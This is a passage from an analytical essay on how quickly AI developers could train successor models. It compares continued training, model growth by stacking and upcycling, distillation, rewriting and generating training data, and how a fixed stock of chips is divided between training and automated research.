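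The size of the base model is another limit. A small network lacks the spare capacity of a large one, so it has to overwrite something to store new material. *Forgetting in Language Models* lists capacity among the factors that determine how much a model forgets. Cursor has decided that it needs a new base, and is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute. It expects a major leap in capability.

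Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new skills at all. Several groups have argued that it mostly makes a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already find. For example, training might raise a model's success rate on a problem from 1 in 50 attempts to 45 in 50. That is a large practical gain, but the base model could already solve the problem. If reinforcement learning did nothing more than this, it would stop helping once the model could reliably do everything its base model did occasionally.

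During Composer 2's training, the average score and the best score from several attempts both rose. Cursor takes this as a sign that the model was finding solutions it could not reach before. This is good evidence against the strongest version of the argument, but it isn't quite conclusive, because a solution that the base model finds once in a thousand attempts will look new in a test that allows only a few.

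An existing model also can't get the full benefit of a better pretraining method. Some architectural changes can be made to it without starting over. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that another Chinese model was adapted to DeepSeek's form of attention with only 20 billion tokens, about a fiftieth of what DeepSeek used, and then matched the original version in fine-tuning loss and on benchmarks. Changes to a model's size or basic layout require more elaborate techniques. A better optimizer or a cleaner dataset can improve only future training.

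A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let the original run count as one unit of effective compute, and suppose a new method is k times as efficient. A new run of the same length then gives k units. If the developer instead continues the old model for a fraction x of the original run, and the old training keeps its full value, the total is 1 + kx. The two are equal when

x = 1 − 1/k

After a twofold improvement, training the old model further for half the length of the original run matches a new run. After a tenfold improvement, the further training has to last 90% as long as the original run, so reusing the old weights saves little. Further training as short as DeepSeek's, at 6.4% of the original run, would reach only 1.13 units after a twofold improvement, compared with 2 for a new run. Further training is therefore a good substitute for a new run when improvements are small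 and frequent, but a poor one after a major advance in pretraining.

### Fast reasoning and slow learning

Some people who expect AI to automate all of AI research still doubt that progress would become extremely fast, because models acquire most of their deep skills in training. A model might reason a couple of hundred times as fast as a person, they argue, but it works with only the skills already in its weights. It can read about a new field, but the judgement a scientist develops over years of practice would come only with the next version, mainly through reinforcement learning. Hard research often requires a person to learn many things in sequence, each depending on the one before. If a model can take only one such step per version, thinking faster hardly helps. AI could then do all the research and still advance on the hardest problems at roughly a human pace, until someone found a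 way for models to learn quickly.

But new versions can be frequent. A problem that requires ten such steps would take two and a half years with a new version every three months, 20 weeks with one every two weeks, and about two days with Cursor's five-hour cycle.

The disagreement is about how much a model can learn in a short update. The five-hour cycle shows that developers can change the weights several times a day, but the reported gains were a few percent on measures such as how often users kept an edit. Cursor released Composer 2.5, which it calls a substantial improvement, about two months after Composer 2. Neither case involved learning a new field of research, where feedback would be slower because experiments can run for days.

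Models may also not need to store every lesson in their weights. A company could log all its experiments and give every automated researcher access to the full record, while human teams lose much of what they learn because people have to explain it to one another. That should work well for results and methods, but reading about thousands of experiments may not give a model the same judgement as training on them. Another reply is that an AI able to automate all of today's research would probably be good enough to invent a faster way of learning. The sceptics accept that such an invention could come at any time, but don't think steady work on current methods makes it predictable.

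If short updates can teach a model only things close to what it already knows, each lesson beyond that would take a full round of post-training. A round now takes from about ten days for a small model such as EngGPT2 to perhaps two months for a model such as Composer 2.5. That is often shorter than a frontier pretraining run, but still very slow compared with how fast the models reason.

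## Starting the successor from its predecessor's weights

Further training normally keeps a network's size and layout, but developers often want the next model to be larger or built differently. Such a model has weights that the old one lacks, so developers usually set all the weights at random and train from the beginning. Model growth instead calculates the new model's starting weights from the old model's, so the new model begins with some of what the old one learned.

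### Enlarging a network without changing its output

*Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) introduced function-preserving transformations, which change a network's shape but leave its output the same for every input. The transformations were meant to speed up research, because people designing a network train many similar versions and usually start each from scratch.

A tiny network shows how this works. It has one input and two hidden units, A and B. Each unit multiplies the input by its incoming weight and replaces a negative result with zero. The output is the sum of the units' values, each multiplied by the unit's outgoing weight. A has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 4, and B has 1 and −5. For an input of 3, A's value is 6 and B's is 3, so the output is

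6 × 4 + 3 × (−5) = 9

To widen the network, we duplicate A. Both copies keep the incoming weight of 2, and each gets half of the outgoing weight:

6 × 2 + 6 × 2 + 3 × (−5) = 9

The copies always have the same value as each other, so the output is unchanged for any other input too.

Training would not make this wider network any more capable, though. Identical copies get identical gradients, so every step changes them identically and they keep acting as one unit. One remedy is to divide the outgoing weight unevenly, for example into 2.5 and 1.5. The output is still 9, but the incoming weights now get different gradients, so the copies become different. Another is to add a unit with a random incoming weight and an outgoing weight of zero. The unit has no effect at first, but training increases its outgoing weight if it is useful.

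Developers can also make a network deeper by adding layers. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to its input, so a new layer whose result is zero changes nothing. But a layer can't learn if all its weights are zero, because no gradient reaches them (Bu, 2025, *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion*). Developers who want to keep the network's output unchanged therefore set only some parts of the new layer to zero.

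### Surgery on OpenAI Five

OpenAI relied on such methods for ten months while training OpenAI Five, a system that played the team video game Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the project. The system began learning by playing against itself on 30 June 2018 and beat the world champions on 13 April 2019.

During that time, OpenAI changed the network to take in more information and choose from more actions, and the game's publisher released new versions. These changes came every week or two, far too often to train a new model each time. OpenAI instead converted the old weights to fit the new network and resumed training, a process it called surgery. It did this more than twenty times, not counting failed attempts, and the network grew from 43 million parameters to 158 million.

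Most of the operations resembled the example above. When OpenAI added an input, such as the time until certain monsters appear, it gave the input a weight of zero. Doubling the network's memory from 2,048 to 4,096 units was harder because the memory feeds back into itself. New weights of zero would have left the new units identical forever, while ordinary random weights would have disrupted the model's play. OpenAI used small random weights, the largest that did not noticeably reduce the model's skill.

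When OpenAI resumed training after surgery, it kept the learning rate at zero for the first few hours so that the optimizer's running averages could adjust. It introduced new actions gradually, in a growing share of the training games. When it gave the model control of an action called buyback all at once, the model used it badly and started adapting its whole strategy to games in which everyone used it badly.

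Surgery let OpenAI move to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the championship match. It also meant OpenAI always had a highly skilled model for tests. Some features matter only in expert play, so OpenAI could not have tested them on a model that was just starting to learn.

### Rerun

After the match, OpenAI trained a second model, Rerun, from scratch with the final network, settings and version of the game. Rerun took about two months, from 18 May to 12 July 2019. (One passage gives 12 June as the end date, which doesn't fit the stated two months.)

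| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | about 10 months | about 2 months |
| Days of training | 180 | at most 55 |
| Compute, in petaflop/s-days | 770 ± 50 | 150 ± 5 |
| Compute, in FLOP | 6.7 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^22 |

A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. OpenAI Five's total was 770 petaflop/s-days by the championship match and 820 when OpenAI switched it off nine days later. Both totals count only the work of updating the weights, which was about 30% of the cost. Playing the training games accounted for most of the rest.

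Rerun used about a fifth of OpenAI Five's compute and won more than 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five. Rerun was still improving when OpenAI stopped training it, whereas OpenAI Five had levelled off at a lower skill. Berner and colleagues call this plateau a weakness of surgery that future work should address.

In one case, a remnant of an old design was making the model worse. An abandoned experiment had left 128 numbers in the network that no longer had a purpose, and surgery couldn't easily remove them. A team member discovered by accident that setting them all to zero made the model win about 55% of games against the unaltered version. Months of training had not produced this improvement, perhaps because it hardly affected the reward that the model was learning from.

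OpenAI had added one item, the Divine Rapier, late in the original training. When it trained the new model from scratch with the item available from the start, the model's skill could decline, and it continued to rise only after OpenAI banned the item. The order in which developers introduce new elements can therefore matter, and adding them gradually is sometimes better.

Rerun used methods that OpenAI had worked out during the previous ten months, so it doesn't show that surgery was a mistake. Berner and colleagues estimate that restarting after each of the twenty or so major surgeries would have taken 40 months, though they admit that in practice they would have made fewer changes. Twenty restarts using as much compute as Rerun would have taken 3,000 petaflop/s-days, compared with 920 for surgery followed by one fresh run. It therefore makes sense for a developer whose methods keep improving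 to modify the existing model while the changes are small and frequent, and to start again once they add up to a large improvement.

### Stacking layers in language models

Measurements on language models are better controlled. In *Stacking Your Transformers*, Du, Luo and colleagues (2024) enlarged models from 400 million parameters to 1.1 billion in several ways. They trained the small models on 10 billion tokens and the enlarged ones on another 97.5 billion, which together took as much compute as training a 1.1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 100 billion.

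The best method was to copy the whole stack of layers and put the copies on top of one another, so that layers 1, 2, 3 become 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. This changes the function the network computes, because the second copy of layer 1 receives input unlike the input layer 1 was trained on. Even so, stacking sped up training by 49.1%. Widening the layers by copying gave no speed-up, and adding random layers slowed training.

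They then built a model with 7 billion parameters by training a quarter of its layers on 10 billion tokens and stacking four copies. The stacked model needed 194 billion tokens to reach the loss that an ordinary model reached with 300 billion. They call this a 54.6% speed-up, since 300 ÷ 194 = 1.546. The time saved is 35%, so a 100-day run would take 65 days. The benefit was about as large as for models with one or three billion parameters. In a separate test, a model with 410 million parameters kept its advantage through 750 billion tokens.

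Bu, a researcher at Meta, reports a much larger saving from starting with a single layer or none at all. In one experiment, a one-layer model was trained for 80% of the planned steps, then was expanded to 60 layers and 7 billion parameters for the remaining 20%. Its final loss was within 0.2% of that of a model trained at full size throughout. The one-layer model has only 0.27 billion parameters, so the first 80% of the steps took about 3% of the full run's compute. The remaining steps took another 20%, for a total of about 23%.

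The last fifth of the run does not explain the whole result, because when Bu trained a full-size model for only that number of steps, it ended with a clearly higher loss. Tests on newer designs, with up to 2 billion parameters, showed three- to fivefold savings that increased with size. Savings like that would cut a 100-day run to between 20 and 33 days. But all the language models were trained on one web-text dataset, in passages of 1,024 tokens, so the tests were very different from a frontier run.

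### Turning a dense model into a mixture of experts

Upcycling converts a trained dense model, in which every token passes through all the weights, into a sparse one, also called a mixture of experts. In each layer, the developer copies one block to make several experts, keeps the other weights, and adds a router, a small network with random weights that sends each token to a few of the experts. The model's output is unchanged at first because the experts are identical, but they become different as they train on different tokens.

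Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, measured how much this saves, using dense models of up to a billion parameters. For a model of fixed size, they found that

loss = constant + A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ × ln D₁)

where D₁ is the number of tokens used to train the dense model, D₂ is the number used after upcycling, and A and the α's are positive constants. More dense training lowers the loss at the moment of upcycling. But it also brings the exponent of D₂ closer to zero, so the loss falls more slowly afterwards.

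Their fitted constants can be used to calculate when training from scratch would do better. The table assumes a dense model with a billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens and then upcycled to eight experts, two of which process each token.

| Tokens after upcycling | Tokens for a fresh run to reach the same loss |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 3.6 billion |
| 10 billion | 16 billion |
| 50 billion | 50 billion |
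| 200 billion | about 145 billion |

Upcycling gives a head start in a short run. The advantage disappears by 50 billion tokens, after which training from the inherited weights is slower than training from random ones. The break-even point is imprecise because the two fitted curves cross at a small angle, so a small error in the fit moves it a lot.

Earlier studies disagreed about how long upcycling keeps its advantage over training from scratch. According to Liew and colleagues, the researchers who introduced upcycling in 2022 upcycled a model trained on 2 trillion tokens with another 0.4 trillion, and a fresh run would have needed 2.4 trillion to match it. A later group found that a fresh run caught up much sooner. Liew and colleagues think both results can be right, because the benefit depends on the size of the dense model and how long it trained. In their own fits, upcycling loses its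 advantage sooner for larger models. They also found that a developer without a suitable dense model should train the mixture of experts directly, because training a dense model just to upcycle it wastes compute.

### Why the saving can shrink

One reason is that the predecessor's training can be a small share of the successor's effective compute. Suppose a successor gets four times its predecessor's training FLOP and uses methods three times as efficient, which is roughly a year's progress at the rates given earlier. The predecessor's training then equals a twelfth of the successor's effective compute. If inheriting the weights saved that much, a 100-day run would be about eight days shorter. With a fixed stock of chips and runs of equal length, only the improvement in methods reduces the share. If methods improved 2.7-fold between one run and the next, as they do when runs are the optimal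 length, the predecessor's share would be 37%.

But inherited weights can save far more compute than it took to train them. Before stacking, training the small version of the 7-billion-parameter model took only as much compute as training the full-size one on 2.5 billion tokens, yet it saved 106 billion tokens. Much of the benefit seems to come from starting with something better than random weights, which a developer can get by briefly training a small model at the beginning of each run. Growing a model this way shortens the run but doesn't remove the need for it.

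A released predecessor differs as a starting point because it has already trained for a very long time. In *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, Liew and Kato (2025) found in more than 450 runs that the upcycling formula also describes stacking, widening and continued pretraining. The longer the first stage of training, the less each further token helped, and this effect was stronger for stacking than for continued pretraining. When they enlarged a model from 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, it did better than a model trained from scratch in short runs, but the model trained from scratch eventually overtook it.

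Heavily trained models also had larger gradients at the start of the second stage. Liew and Kato take this as a sign that the models' weights sit in a steep region where further changes are difficult. Their formula also predicts that, in a long enough second stage, a briefly trained base should beat a heavily trained one. They tested this prediction with a very small model, but the results were too noisy to confirm it or rule it out.

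In *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026) widened models to as many as 1.2 billion parameters and found a limit to how much growth is worthwhile. Doubling the size was the most reliable choice. With much larger increases, the old model makes up so little of the new one that the starting weights are close to random. Past the limit, the inherited weights do harm because they hold the network near a poorer solution.

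Preserving the old function may add to the problem. Copied units tend to remain alike even when some noise is added, so the larger network doesn't use all its capacity. Mallik and colleagues got better results by multiplying the old weights by 0.4, filling the new positions with zeros and adding noise everywhere. The enlarged model starts out worse than its predecessor but recovers within a few steps, then learns faster than a fresh model or one grown by the *Net2Net* method.

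The gains were clearest with no more than 20 training tokens per parameter and shrank in longer runs. Llama 3.1 405B and Microsoft AI's base model were both trained on more than that, so widening would probably help such runs little. These limits may not apply to Bu's method, which makes the network many times deeper, or to stacking, which did much better than widening in Du and colleagues' comparison. But Liew and Kato saw diminishing returns with stacking too.

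*Beyond Sunk Costs* (2025) reports a more encouraging result at a larger scale. It started with a mixture of experts with 17 billion parameters, doubled its layers from 28 to 56, trained it on another 300 billion tokens, and then doubled the experts in each layer from 96 to 192. The final model had 70 billion parameters, and training used a trillion tokens in total. Growth brought substantial gains even though the original model had almost stopped improving, and it made better use of the compute already used than starting from scratch would have. But a trillion tokens is only a fraction of a frontier run, and in the smaller studies the fresh model's advantage appeared in long runs.

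### What developers disclose

The clearest disclosure from a developer of large models is the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) from the Chinese delivery company Meituan. It describes a mixture-of-experts model with 560 billion parameters that performed comparably to DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2. Meituan first trained a 14-layer version on tens of billions of tokens, then stacked two copies to make the 28-layer model. In tests on a smaller model, the loss rose right after stacking, then fell faster than that of a randomly initialised model and ended lower.

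Meituan trained the 14-layer model for this purpose rather than reusing an earlier release. It did so on less than half a percent of the more than 20 trillion tokens in the full run, which took 30 days. Meituan warns that training the small model for too long may make the large one learn less from each token, which agrees with Liew and Kato. This is good evidence that growth works in a large production run, but it doesn't show that a company can skip most of a run by enlarging last year's model.

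There is less evidence about the leading American companies. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), which describes building a 120-billion-parameter model from a smaller trained one, calls growth an "open secret" in the field. Its example is OpenAI's GPT-4 report, but that report describes predicting a large model's performance from smaller runs, which doesn't require reusing weights. Mallik and colleagues, writing a month earlier, concluded that growth remains largely absent from production training.

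The few public statements about particular models mostly suggest that those models do not start from a predecessor's weights. Google's statement about Gemini 3 Pro seems to rule out that it is an enlarged version of a previous release, and Cursor is training its next, larger base model from scratch.

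## Using the predecessor as teacher and source of training data

A successor that starts from random weights can still learn from its predecessor's output. The developer can train it to match the older model's predictions, a method called distillation, or have the older model choose, rewrite or write its training text. The successor can differ from its predecessor in size and architecture, which is harder when it inherits the older model's weights. Both methods can reduce the number of tokens the successor needs, but running the older model also takes chip time, which should be counted in the total for retraining.

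### Learning from probabilities instead of words

The ordinary pretraining loss depends only on the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. In distillation, a trained model (the teacher) produces a probability for every possible token at each position, and the new model (the student) learns to match them. The loss at one position is

distillation loss = −Σ (teacher's probability × ln of student's probability)

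summed over all possible tokens. Many developers mix the two:

total loss = (1 − λ) × ordinary loss + λ × distillation loss

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the student follows the teacher.

Suppose the student has to predict the last word of "she poured a cup of tea" from only four choices. It gives "tea" a probability of 0.40, so the ordinary loss is −ln 0.40 = 0.92. The distillation loss is 1.54. Training on either loss raises or lowers the student's score for each word in proportion to the target probability minus the student's current probability. In ordinary training, the target is 1 for the actual word and 0 for all others.

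| Word | Teacher | Student | Push from the text | Push from the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.50 | 0.40 | +0.60 | +0.10 |
| coffee | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.10 | +0.30 |
| water | 0.09 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.11 |
| sand | 0.01 | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.29 |

Training on the text makes the student less likely to predict "coffee", although coffee is nearly as likely as tea after those words, while training on the teacher's predictions makes it more likely to do so. A student learning from text alone would learn how likely "coffee" is only after many similar sentences, some of which end in "coffee". The teacher's predictions give it that information from a single sentence.

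### When distillation beats ordinary training

In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, most of them at Apple, measured how much distillation helps. The student and teacher models had 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and were trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities (λ = 1). A formula fitted to the results predicted a student's loss to within about 1%.

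They count the compute as

total = student's training + teacher's predictions + teacher's own training

and leave out the last term if the teacher already exists. Making a prediction takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, while training takes 6. A teacher as large as the student therefore adds a third to the cost of each token, and distillation has to save more than a quarter of the tokens to be worthwhile.

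If a developer had to train a teacher just to produce one student, ordinary training always gave a lower loss than distillation for the same total compute. Distillation was more efficient only if the teacher already existed or had other uses, and only until the student's training reached a threshold where ordinary training caught up. That threshold rises with the student's size.

A developer in a feedback loop easily meets the condition about the teacher, since the predecessor exists and is already doing research. The bigger concern is the limit on training, because it's uncertain whether a frontier run would stay within it. Frontier models train on 15 trillion tokens or more, about thirty times the most that Busbridge and colleagues used.

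Researchers have also found that a better teacher can produce a worse student, a problem known as the capacity gap. As the teacher improves, its predictions become harder for the student to match, and eventually this difficulty outweighs the benefit of the better predictions.

Distillation works well for catching up with a stronger model, but the developer of the strongest model has no stronger one to learn from. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, smaller companies can in effect multiply their compute severalfold by training on the outputs of leading models, and Anthropic alleges that three Chinese developers did so illicitly.

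### Surpassing the teacher

In the formula of Busbridge and colleagues, a student that learns only from a teacher would only match the teacher's loss, even if the student had unlimited size and data. The student did beat its teacher in some of their runs, but a developer needs a successor to beat its predecessor reliably.

One solution is to stop the teaching early. *A Little Help Goes a Long Way* (Rawat, Sadhanala and colleagues, 2024) tested this at Google with a teacher of 1.5 billion parameters and a student of 2.8 billion. The student learned partly from the teacher for the first 36,000 of 208,000 training steps, then only from the text. The idea is that a weak teacher is reliable on easy text, which networks learn first. Once the student moves on to harder text, the teacher's errors matter more than the extra information it provides.

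After 146,000 steps, the student matched the average benchmark score of an ordinary run. The teacher's predictions added about an eighth to the computation for each early step, so the net saving was 28%. Continuing the teaching to the end held the student back to an average of 44.4, compared with 47.3 for the ordinary run and 42.6 for the teacher.

The 28% figure may be too optimistic because it depends on benchmark scores. After all 208,000 steps, the briefly taught student had a loss of 1.863 and the ordinary model had a loss of 1.868. The ordinary model's loss was still falling slowly, and at that rate it would need perhaps 6% more steps to close the 0.005 gap.

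*Strong Teacher Not Needed* (Lu and Liu, 2026) tested weak teachers more systematically. Lu and Liu trained 24 teachers, one for each combination of four sizes (0.7 to 8 billion parameters) and six amounts of data (10 to 300 billion tokens). Each taught a 1.7-billion-parameter student throughout a 50-billion-token run, and Lu and Liu chose the best λ for each pair. Most of the weaker teachers helped on at least some tests when λ was low, often 0.2.

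Even a teacher with the same size and training as the student improved the student's perplexity by 1.0% on text like the training data and 3.5% on other text, and raised its benchmark accuracy by 1.5%. But these comparisons hold the number of tokens fixed and leave out the compute needed to run the teacher. Among the paper's ordinary models of this size, one trained on 80 billion tokens had about 5% lower perplexity on text like the training data than one trained on 50 billion. A 1% improvement is therefore equivalent to training on roughly a tenth more tokens, and by the same method the 3.5% improvement on other text is equivalent to about a quarter more. Running the teacher adds a third to the compute, so the developer would do better to use that compute to train the student for longer.

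A same-size teacher trained on 300 billion tokens gave gains equivalent to roughly 35% and 65% more training tokens, which outweighed the overhead of using it. But that teacher had six times as much training as the student. In a feedback loop, the teacher is usually weaker than the student, and results with weaker teachers were mixed. When smaller models taught an 8-billion-parameter student, its perplexity got 0.6% to 3.2% worse on familiar text but improved by 1.4% to 4.8% on other text.

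Distillation therefore seems unlikely to shorten a frontier successor's run by much. At best, the predecessor would teach for a short period at the start, which limits the compute spent on running it. A developer can also store the teacher's predictions and reuse them for several students.

### Filtering and rewriting the training text

Lu and Liu note that recent commercial models mostly learn from text that other models produced, rather than from a teacher's probabilities. The simplest use of an older model is as a filter. For the public dataset FineWeb-Edu, Meta's Llama 3 70B graded web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a small classifier learned to imitate the grades so that it could process the whole web with little computation. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on pages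 from each end of the scale. Training on pages graded 4 or 5 gave an average benchmark score of 11.8, compared with 8.8 for pages graded 0 or 1.

The filter can also account for what the student is ready to learn. In a second version of their experiment, Rawat and colleagues used an early checkpoint of the small model to select text that was difficult but still learnable for the model, ignoring tokens outside the checkpoint's top ten predictions. This raised the student's final average from 47.9 to 48.3.

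A model can go further and rewrite a web page as, say, a tutorial, a list of questions and answers, or a mathematical problem with a worked solution. The facts come from the page, so the model doesn't need to know much about the subject.

*BeyondWeb* (2025), by the data company DatologyAI, reports some of the largest savings. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader comparison made at Meta, using more than a thousand models of up to 3 billion parameters.

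| Source | Training text | Baseline | Saving in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BeyondWeb* | rewritten pages, in an 8-billion-parameter model | RedPajama, lightly curated web text | 7.7-fold |
| *BeyondWeb* | the same | Nemotron-Synth, text rewritten by NVIDIA | 2.7-fold |
| Kang and colleagues | one third rewritten, two thirds ordinary web text | unfiltered web text | 5- to 10-fold, with large amounts of data |

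The size of the saving depends heavily on the baseline. Frontier developers stopped training on unfiltered web text years ago, so the 2.7-fold saving is probably closest to what one of them might gain, though even that figure comes from a company that sells data curation. The saving also arises only once, because if the predecessor already learned from rewritten text, its successor benefits only from later improvements in the rewriting.

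Some of the gain may come from practice with the tests' format. Most benchmarks consist of questions, and DatologyAI estimates that less than 3% of web text is conversational. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better data with data that resembles the benchmark. Their rewritten text greatly raised scores on reading comprehension and factual knowledge but lowered them on two tests of common sense.

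Still, a controlled test in *BeyondWeb* suggests that rewriting does improve training data. The test trained models with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. Accuracy was 45.5% when the models trained twice on the same 10 billion tokens of good web text, 46.2% when they trained on 20 billion different tokens, and 49.2% when they trained on the 10 billion tokens once in the original and once in rewritten form.

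Developers now use existing models to generate training text on a very large scale. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model with 13 billion active parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens. The training text came from a collection of 20 trillion tokens, more than 8 trillion of which DatologyAI generated. Around 6.5 trillion of the generated tokens were rewritten web pages, and most of the rest were code and multilingual text. There was no comparison run without the generated text, so the saving is unknown.

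### The cost of generating text

If a model as large as the student generates all of the student's training text, generating the text takes a third as many FLOP as the training. The 2.7-fold saving in *BeyondWeb* would then still be about twofold. In practice, two things would shrink it further. The model also has to process the source pages, and chips are usually less efficient at generating text than at training because a model generates one token at a time.

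The measured GPU time needed to produce training data varies greatly with the size of the model that generates it. Niklaus and colleagues used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to produce FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens, in about 14,700 hours of H100 time. REWIRE, an earlier dataset of 400 billion tokens, took about 352,000 hours with a 70-billion-parameter model.

These rates give very different totals for Trinity Large. At the speed Meta got from its H100s, the training run would take about 0.9 million chip-hours. Writing 8 trillion tokens would add 240,000 chip-hours at FinePhrase's rate, about a quarter as much as the training, or 7 million at REWIRE's rate, nearly eight times as much.

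Rewriting training data with a small model usually works as well as using a large one. Niklaus and colleagues found little benefit from writers above 1 billion parameters, *BeyondWeb* reports little above 3 billion, and Kang and colleagues found none above about 8 billion. Using a small writer saves compute, but these results also mean that this kind of rewriting hardly improves as the predecessor gets smarter. It can shorten a run, but it does little to make each generation of models better at helping the next. The students in these tests were small, though. In Niklaus and colleagues' tests, students with 2.9 and 6.2 billion parameters did slightly better with a 12-billion-parameter writer than with a 1-billion one, so the best writer size might rise for frontier models.

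Some methods save text rather than compute. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes SynPro, which uses reinforcement learning to train a writer model that generates more training data from a small collection of text. Training and running the writer took 26.7% of the total compute for a student with 400 million parameters and 19.2% for one with 1.1 billion. The whole process used 5.0 and 2.6 times as much compute, respectively, as repeating the original text. That may be a good use of compute for a developer that has run out of text, but it would lengthen the wait for the next model if chips are the limit.

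Generating training data need not lengthen the training run. Each page can be generated independently, so any number of chips can work in parallel, before the run starts if necessary, and the same data can be used to train several models. But with a fixed stock of chips, generating data takes chip time away from training and research. Transformer cites guesses that data generation uses about 20% of AI companies' compute.

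### Repeated training on model output

Text generated by a model is less varied than the text the model was trained on. Suppose a fact appears on average once in every million pages. Even a model that reproduced this frequency perfectly would leave the fact out of a new set of a million pages 37% of the time, and a successor trained only on those pages could not learn it. Over several generations, an increasing amount of rare material would disappear. Researchers call this deterioration model collapse.

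Models that generate training data can also repeat themselves. Niklaus and colleagues used two models to turn web pages into mathematical problems. Of 1,000 outputs from Qwen 3, 115 began with the same words, while the most common opening from SmolLM2 appeared three times. Qwen 3 followed the instructions more faithfully, but SmolLM2's more varied text produced better student models.

Mixing in human text reduces the problem. In the same study, student models trained only on rewritten tutorials scored 12.3, while those trained on half tutorials and half ordinary web pages scored 14.3. Kang and colleagues found no sign of collapse with rewritten text, but mixtures containing textbooks that a model wrote from scratch showed the pattern predicted by the theory.

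These experiments cover only one round, starting from human text, but a rapid feedback loop could go through many rounds in a year. Keeping the original human text in the mixture should prevent the worst losses, but it can't supply examples of skills that people don't have.

### Data beyond the human level

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data will slow the feedback loop without stopping it. Software progress means getting the same capability from less compute and less data, so the loop doesn't require ever more text. Researchers can also reuse data in many experiments.

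Data quality is a harder problem. So far, developers have improved it mainly by drawing on what people already know. They filter out bad pages, pay experts for demonstrations, and build tasks in which a model has to recreate software that people wrote. Once models are better than the best experts, people can't supply better examples, so the models have to create them.

They can do this because it is often easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it. A developer can also have a model think for a long time about a problem, then train its successor to reach the same answer quickly. This also gets around the weak-teacher problem, since the predecessor's slow, careful answer may be better than its successor's first guess.

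The method could use a lot of compute. Suppose the predecessor is as large as its successor and writes 100 tokens of reasoning for every token that ends up in the training data. Each final token then takes 33 times as much compute to produce as to train on. If such tokens made up only 3% of the training data, producing them would take as much compute as the whole training run.

Forethought also expects what it calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models understand the transformer well because people have written millions of explanations, discussions and implementations of it. If AI systems replaced it with something new, the next model would have only those systems' own account of it to learn from. Current models need many varied examples to learn a concept properly, so the developer would have to generate those examples or find a training method that needs fewer.

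Forethought mainly argues that these handicaps apply about equally to every generation. If three steps of progress would have taken six months, three months and six weeks, and each takes 50% longer, they take nine months, four and a half months and nine weeks. Each step still takes half as long as the one before. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long.

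This depends on the handicap staying roughly constant. If it doubled at every step, it would cancel the acceleration, and each step would take as long as the last. No measurements exist for models above the human level, but Forethought points out that data in many fields is already close to the level of the best experts, apparently without a slowdown in software progress. This is some evidence that the effect is small.

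### Skills that nobody has written down

Sceptics think the shortage of data will start earlier, in the skills needed for AI research itself. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the research organisation GovAI, told Transformer that much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, such as how to judge which experiments are worth running, coordinate dozens of research projects and operate enormous computing clusters. A more efficient learning method can't help if the data doesn't exist. Reed imagines every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wearing a camera and describing their work. Collecting enough recordings would take months, the first attempt to train on them would fail, and repeated delays of this kind could add several years to the process.

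People who sell training data see a similar limit today. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds reinforcement learning tasks for frontier developers. Building tasks that teach a model to resist attacks requires experts in attacking models, and few are available to hire. McIntyre warns that anyone who tries to go too fast will "just produce slop".

Forethought replies that an AI company has complete access to its own research. It can see where its models fail, have them write demonstrations and tests for those weaknesses, and ask its human researchers for help with anything they still do better. This is convincing for programming and small experiments, where results come quickly, but less so for choosing a research direction, because the company may not learn whether a choice was good until a large model has finished training. Chip manufacturing, Reed's most vivid example, lies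 outside a loop that improves only software. Forethought agrees that a lack of data might significantly delay the point at which AI can do all AI research.

If the sceptics are right, training would no longer be the only slow step. Suppose each generation needed new recordings of human work that took three months to collect. The developer could collect them while the previous model was training, so at first they might add no delay. But once training runs took only a month, the developer would have to wait for the recordings, and training more efficiently would not bring the next model any sooner.

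## Dividing a fixed stock of chips between training and AI researchers

A developer with automated researchers uses its chips for final training runs, for experiments and for running the researchers themselves. A final training run produces a model that the developer will release or put to work. Experiments include test runs of new methods at various sizes and whole models that never leave the company. The researchers need chips because every token they read or write requires a pass through their model's weights. When the stock of chips is fixed, a training run both delays the next model and slows research in the meantime, because it occupies chips that the researchers and experiments could have used.

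### How developers have divided their chips

OpenAI's spending in 2024 is the best-documented case. Epoch AI estimates, from figures the company showed investors, that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development (R&D) and $1.8 billion on running models for customers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final training runs of OpenAI's released models cost roughly $500 million, about a tenth of the R&D total. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Denain and Wu also made the same estimate for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

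The last column of the table comes from the same OpenAI figures and from Epoch AI's breakdown of spending at the other three companies. For the Chinese developers, the two columns cover slightly different months.

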